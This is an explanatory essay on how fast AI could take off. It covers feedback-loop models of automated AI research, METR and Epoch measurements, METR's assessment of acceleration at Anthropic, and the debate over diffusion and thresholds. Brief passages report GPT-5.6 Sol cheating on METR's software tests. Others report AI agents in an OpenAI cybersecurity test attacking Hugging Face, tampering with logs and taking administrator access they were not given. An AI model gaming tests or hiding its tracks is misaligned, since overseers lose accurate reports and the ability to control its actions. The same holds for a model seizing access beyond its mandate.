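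Chan and colleagues used the averages from the three subfields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. With these values, the pace varies with *A*^0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace becomes ten times faster after about eight and a half doublings, which take about 17 months. Software would then progress as much in about five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

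This result depends on *r* staying the same and no other bottleneck appearing, as Chan and colleagues say. It also depends on the starting pace. If efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, and the tenfold acceleration takes almost two and a half years. The λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, although models of this kind normally assume that λ is at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same makes little difference, as the acceleration then takes about 23 months.

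Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. On that assumption, if software progress became ten times as fast, AI as a whole would improve only about five times as fast, unless the supply of chips also grew faster.

On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI systems are good enough, assuming they need no more computing power to run than they do now. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If the additional AI researchers helped at all, the first doubling would take less than 4.5 months.

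### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. The speed of progress would then depend on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Researchers could design experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate, but the value of some ideas may only become clear in very large training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how well labour can substitute for computing power by examining how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to a price change by shifting heavily towards the cheaper input, the two inputs are good substitutes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another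 with the elasticity of substitution. More labour can make up for a fixed supply of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing was 2.58, so labour could replace computing fairly easily. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ because computing has become cheaper, while experiments near the size of the largest models have become more expensive as those models have grown.

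If the first version is right, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, *r* above 1. If the second is right, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. A fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. They come from 27 observations. Because the companies publish so little, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that computing for research was always a third of computing for training. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout their data, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with about nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs.

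Ho and Whitfill considered an intermediate case, in which more labour always helps, but helps less if computing power stays fixed. Based on company spending, they estimated that computing makes up about two thirds of the research effort. Extra labour adds only to the remaining third, so the effective *r* falls to a third of its original value. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and progress gradually slows.

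Even a strict bottleneck may leave room for a large acceleration. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a common formula in which labour and computing are moderately poor substitutes. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so ten years of progress would take four months. The formula rules out an endless acceleration but not a takeoff of months to years.

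A shortage of computing power could also slow progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the initial training of language models have improved about 2.5-fold a year when developers train at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Some innovations help only in larger training runs. If AI researchers discovered many such innovations while the supply of chips stood still, they would get most of the benefit only once they had more chips. This suggests that past estimates of *r* are too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly.

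### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Developers already rely less on internet text in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts at a problem, check them automatically and learn from the successful ones. This method suits AI research well because an AI system can change some code, run it and measure whether training became faster. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

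So the loop could speed up progress in some fields and have little effect on others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in software and mathematics and slow progress in messier work. Narrow gains might still lead to broad ones, for instance if an AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

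### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of the work in a research project instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. If the tasks must be done one after another, the project finishes ten times faster, and improving the AI at the tasks it already does can't speed it up further. Automating half of the remaining work would double the speed. Progress therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks, and nobody has good data on which tasks those will be. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers at OpenAI can solve in hours or days.

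Uneven automation can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, efficiency rises quickly at first. But even if the improved process eventually needs no computing power, training still needs half as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. A company could easily mistake a spurt for the beginning of an explosion.

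### Training runs and Ord's generation time

A large training run can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the time software takes to double in efficiency falls below three months after about eight months, and is down to two weeks at the point of tenfold acceleration. Each training run would then have to deliver several doublings, or developers would have to improve models without training new ones from scratch. Developers can already do this to some extent by giving an existing model further training or better tools, but Chan and colleagues do not know how far these methods can go.

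Ord's analysis centres on this delay. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". In the standard equation, feedback is instantaneous, so whenever *r* is above 1 the curve rises to infinity at a definite date. With Chan and colleagues' figures, this happens after 19 months, only two months after the tenfold acceleration. Nobody expects infinite progress, so the model must fail before then.

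Ord replaces the smooth curve with steps that each take some time. He proves that *A* can reach infinity by a definite date only if the steps shrink towards zero quickly enough. He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no step can take less than, say, three months, *A* never reaches infinity. When each step doubles efficiency, growth levels off at 16-fold a year.

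Generation times vary from seconds, for an AI system that rewrites the program around it, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes a model capable. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin with exponential growth at a human pace. Growth would then speed up as automation shortened the generation time, and settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time couldn't get any shorter. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit.

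His argument makes a takeoff of days less plausible but does little to rule out one of months or years. He points out that running the present trend ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. He also warns that short-term measurements cannot confirm or exclude an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability that no AI has reached.

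### The strength of the loop in 2026

The model so far assumes full automation, which AI companies have not achieved. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition. Let *e* be the percentage by which research effort grows when software becomes 1% more efficient. If human staff and computing power stay constant, progress accelerates when *r* × *e* is above 1. In the simple model of full automation, *e* is 1, so *r* must exceed 1. With partial automation, *e* is normally smaller because people still do part of the work.

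They put *r* at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. Research effort therefore has to triple whenever efficiency does. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, to see how close AI companies are. They assumed the older model did not affect productivity and used a more recent survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting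 stronger.

The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Chan and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. But if algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues cite, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. The average also hides any recent change. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies have most of the missing figures, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require the companies to report them.

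### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 model, the source of the takeoff odds given earlier, covers the whole period from partial to full automation and includes chips and investment as well as software. It assumes that AI's ability depends on effective compute. Full automation requires more effective compute than 20% automation, where Davidson starts measuring the takeoff, and the takeoff lasts as long as developers need to close this gap. In the model, effective compute grows faster during the takeoff because companies invest more in AI as it becomes more useful, and because AI does a growing share of the research on chips and software.

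His central guess was that full automation would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If effective compute keeps growing 12- to 15-fold a year, it will grow 10,000-fold in about three and a half years, only slightly longer than his median of three years for closing that gap. A takeoff of this length could therefore happen without an intelligence explosion, as long as companies can keep increasing their computing power.

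The size of the gap is the weakest part of the model, because nobody has seen an AI that can do every cognitive task. At the same rate of growth, developers would close a hundredfold gap in under two years and a millionfold gap in a little over five.

### Values for weeks, years and decades

As a rough yardstick, the table shows how long software alone would take to improve by the same factor of 10,000 after full automation, with a fixed number of chips and β at 1. The middle column assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly today's pace. The right-hand column assumes that automation makes research ten times faster from the first day.

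| *r* | Starting at today's pace | Starting ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 180 years | 18 years |
| 0.7 | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.9 | 8 years | 9 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 3 months |
| 1.4 | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| 1.9 | 10 months | 4 weeks |

At today's pace, any *r* from about 0.85 to 1.9 gives a takeoff of months to years. A moderate takeoff therefore doesn't require *r* to be above 1, the threshold most of the debate is about. The range includes the value of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimates before they account for limited computing power.

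A takeoff lasting decades requires an *r* of roughly 0.8 or less, which is likely if experiments need a lot of computing power. It also requires chips to stay scarce and automation to cause no large jump at the start. With an *r* of 0.7, a tenfold jump shortens 24 years to less than two and a half.

A takeoff of weeks requires an *r* well above 1, a large jump at the start and a generation time of days. Training runs make such a short generation time hard to achieve. If each generation of AI takes three months to train and is ten times as efficient as the last, a 10,000-fold improvement takes four generations, or one year. If each is only twice as efficient, it takes a little over three years.

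## How fast is AI improving now?

Two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, suggest that AI has improved roughly twice as fast since 2024 as before. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had probably doubled its pace over the previous year. That finding is much less certain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence for it.

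### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR paid people to attempt a set of mostly software-related tasks, with extra money for speed or success. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, as the blog emptysqua.re explains, so people who gave up, got it wrong or ran past eight hours don't count. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to the results:

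chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and matters more to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

The table's figures come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview is approximate.

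| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3–4 hours |

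METR originally estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold growth a year. Other estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months, or eightfold growth a year.

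The estimates differ so much because they depend on a few recent models with very wide ranges. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the central figure quadrupled in six months, doubling every three months. But the range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the doubling time over those six months could be as short as six weeks or as long as seven months. The 80% horizon also grew more slowly than the 50% horizon in the last step before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer.

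The forum essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can increase this spending very quickly only while it is a small part of their budget.

METR's measurements have since become too imprecise to test this prediction, because Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated so often that METR's estimate of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's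 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a narrower ability, which is what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. It puts this horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra may therefore be several years ahead of their forecast, although the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of their tasks.

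### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows steadier progress. Its best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to about 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year instead of 8. Over the last 13 months of this series, it rose at about 16 points a year, so the pace has changed little since the speed-up.

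Much of the speed-up probably came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In December 2024, o1, the first such model, scored about 142, while the best model without this ability scored 135 in Epoch AI's table. At the earlier pace, a seven-point gain would have taken almost eleven months.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because each new record adds another point to the recent part of the graph. To guard against this, Epoch AI selected data in four ways and fitted eight curves to each selection, ranging from constant progress to rapid acceleration. One of the four selections fills in the days between records, so that a burst of releases gets no extra weight. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

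The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year would mean three doublings, or one every four months. This is only a partial check, since the rule comes from models that appear in both series.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

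Both measures mostly cover publicly available models. Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, and METR recently got an unusually close look at some of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staff numbers and internal use of AI.

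METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the calculation includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a slightly earlier estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the increase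 to 1.9 to the data from unreleased models.

The result depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis choices, and that the estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Naam favours a third explanation, that Anthropic was partly catching up with companies that had been ahead. If he is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration did not speed up progress in the best available AI.

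METR listed other reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

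METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the company's pace has doubled, it would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding may be compatible with METR's view, since spending also covers staff, data and experiments.

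Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in their own productivity. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a company doesn't speed up 12-fold just because its employees do some of their work 12 times faster.

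The amount of code gives a more cautious estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as before. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and the work follows a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas), their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

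Research also needs computing power for experiments, so even that gain would not make the company's models improve 2.8 times as fast. If labour makes up a third of the total research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's intermediate case, the effort rises by a factor of only 2.8^(1/3), or about 1.4. With the staff's 12-fold estimate, the same formula gives 2.3. METR's estimate of about two is plausible because it lies between these figures, but the figures are too rough to confirm it.

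Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly as an assistant. It can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, although METR saw signs that this might soon change. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

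### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

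The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the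 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi. For that document, METR tested the model on five tasks over ten working days (METR 2026), a much smaller effort than its later assessment.

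These figures conflict less than they seem to. METR's interval for the rise in Anthropic's scores starts at 1.5 and includes 2, so we can't tell from its data whether the company had just reached the threshold or was still some way below it. Anthropic's pace had probably increased, though, unless the all-developer comparison or one of the lowest alternative estimates is more accurate.

### Research tasks inside the companies

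Other figures measure how much research AI can do by itself. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November, reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

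OpenAI's researchers are also using the agents much more. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI asked researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power or staff they would trade to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result.

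Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents achieve 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, even after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates that extend METR's measurements using the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's way of measuring tasks explains part of the gap, since an expert who knows a project well may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. But Naam argues that the gap is too large for this to explain fully, and that it is growing.

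His conclusion depends on the choice of 80%. If METR's curve is fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for March and the two for October, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. On the same curves the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which is close to Naam's figure and implies a doubling time of about 19 months. OpenAI's agents can attempt much longer tasks than before, but they still often fail at short ones. (Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures require extending it to tasks shorter than those in the data.)

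Tests of research skill give equally mixed results. METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had already worked on for almost two years. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to gain 1%.

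Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

### Does the record fit a continuous, moderate takeoff?

The record so far fits continuous progress. The 2024 speed-up and Anthropic's acceleration, if it is real, are both changes in slope. A jump of even two years' progress would raise the Epoch index by about 30 points at once, and no release since GPT-4 has come close to that.

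The likely duration is harder to judge. For scale, the table shows how long each trend would take to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work. These figures are extrapolations, not forecasts, and an AI that could do such tasks might still fail at many others.

| Measure | Starting point | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours | 7 months | 4 years |
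| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 16 hours | 89 days | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 50% success | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 80% success | 16 minutes | 19 months | 20 years |

The first four rows are consistent with a moderate takeoff, and even METR's fastest trend takes more than a year and a half. Only the last row points to a slow one. So the most useful evidence for a slower course would be an 80% horizon on real research tasks that stays almost flat through 2027 while benchmark scores keep rising. If that horizon instead starts to double every few months, the case for a slow takeoff loses its best current evidence.

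A faster takeoff would show up first in how fast the index rises across all developers. METR's figure of 1.4 is compatible with modest acceleration. If that figure rose to two and kept growing, with each doubling of the pace taking less time than the last, AI research would be speeding itself up as models of an intelligence explosion describe. Scores from a single company can't establish this, especially if outsiders see them only after a release.

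Companies could publish such a signal earlier. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has released figures on the perplexity of its base models, which measures how poorly they predict text before any further training, and proposed using it to track progress. Perplexity needs no human testers or graded tasks, so a company can measure it as soon as initial training ends. But it would miss any gains from reinforcement learning and better tools, which account for much of the progress since 2024.

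## Could the change be slower, or more abrupt?

The change could be slower or more abrupt. The best evidence for a slower course is that firms are adopting AI much more slowly than its abilities are growing. The case for an abrupt course depends mainly on what happens once AI can do all AI research, which nobody has observed yet. The two views are partly compatible, because the first is mostly about how fast people adopt AI and the second is mostly about how fast it improves.

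### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for a slower course. They expect AI to transform society over decades and to remain a tool under human control. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. Training a better language model is an invention, and building a legal research tool on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, generative AI has so far brought mostly inventions, a few innovations and very little diffusion.

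In a presentation also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides diffusion further into early adoption and adaptation. In programming, people who use an AI code editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Adaptation comes later, when people change how they work or live, for example by having software made for each person. He also warns that tests of a model don't show whether the products built on it are useful.

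If diffusion is the slowest stage, faster invention saves little time. Suppose a new kind of AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and twenty to spread. Automating the invention completely would shorten the whole process from 25 years to 23.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Electricity took nearly forty years to show up clearly in productivity statistics.

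### Adoption since late 2025

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, 2026) both report the survey. Adoption grew by about a fifth, while METR's 50% time horizon for the best model more than tripled between November and the spring. If adoption keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031, or in late 2029 if it instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies.

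Large companies are using AI agents more widely, but with little visible effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Programming is a stronger test, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If the two percentages apply to the same projects, each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Perhaps the extra code made the releases better, but the flat downloads suggest users gained little.

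Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these results, though other evidence fits their view less well. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew about twice as fast in 2025 as forecasters had expected, so customers were finding some use for the products. AI is also getting better at paid work. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. Unlike much office work, though, freelance jobs come with written instructions.

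Some people who expect very fast progress agree that current systems are hard to use in ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the changes Patel predicts. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but he concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. He thinks it would be naive to assume that a system such as GPT-6 can automate all office work.

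### Fast progress without wide adoption

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could become far more capable inside a few companies before the rest of the economy has changed much. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without finding customers, persuading a regulator or retraining a large workforce. Diffusion may therefore take decades in hospitals but only weeks in an AI company. If those companies then built much better AI, the delays elsewhere would be a poor guide to later progress.

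oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related objection. She accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI resembles earlier technologies.

Experience inside AI companies partly supports both sides. Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, but the pace of improvement only about doubled, so even an eager adopter loses most of the apparent gain between individual tasks and the final result. A doubling is still far more than most firms can report, and this one affects the development of AI itself.

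Some dangers don't require wide adoption. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae's report of Christiano's account, the agents also tampered with logs and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what an AI can do and the power it has to act on the world, and they expect people to keep control of that power. The July attack weakens this argument, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. It doesn't refute their forecast for the economy, since an AI that can break into computers may still take decades to change how hospitals work.

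### The argument from thresholds

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that general ability may have thresholds. AI could improve steadily for years and then gain many new abilities at once after one more ordinary improvement. The standard example is the human brain, which is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar structure. Yet only humans have built cities and flown to the Moon, and nobody could have predicted this by studying chimpanzees.

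Thresholds would be especially hard to foresee in modern AI. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares explains that developers grow AI systems rather than build them. A training process adjusts up to trillions of numbers until the system works, and the developers understand the process but not the result. They have no design that would let them calculate which ability will appear next.

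Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor as an analogy in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As long as each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average, any reaction died out. Then one more layer, much like the others, pushed that average above one, and the reaction began to sustain itself. The returns to research effort, *r*, have a similar threshold at 1.

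But the reactor was still manageable after it crossed the threshold. Each neutron produced about 1.0006 new ones, some of them after a delay, so the power took about two minutes to double and Fermi could shut the reactor down. Without the delay, it would have doubled far faster. Similarly, AI research could cross a threshold and still take months or years to accelerate if each cycle of the feedback loop is slow enough.

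### Christiano's replies

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for technology, so a large improvement in general problem-solving could remain undiscovered for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find weak versions first. He expects an AI that is mediocre at AI research to arrive before one that is brilliant at it.

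He also expects large jumps to be rarer where many people compete. If a simple change could make AI ten times as useful, some company would probably have found part of the gain already. Yudkowsky is much less confident that competitors find such improvements early.

Yudkowsky considers AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, an example of a sudden leap. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump. He asked what a graph of the strength of chess programs over time would look like, and whether the switch to neural networks would stand out on it. Neither that graph nor AlphaGo can settle whether progress in general AI will be abrupt, since Go attracted little investment before DeepMind took it up and general AI now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars.

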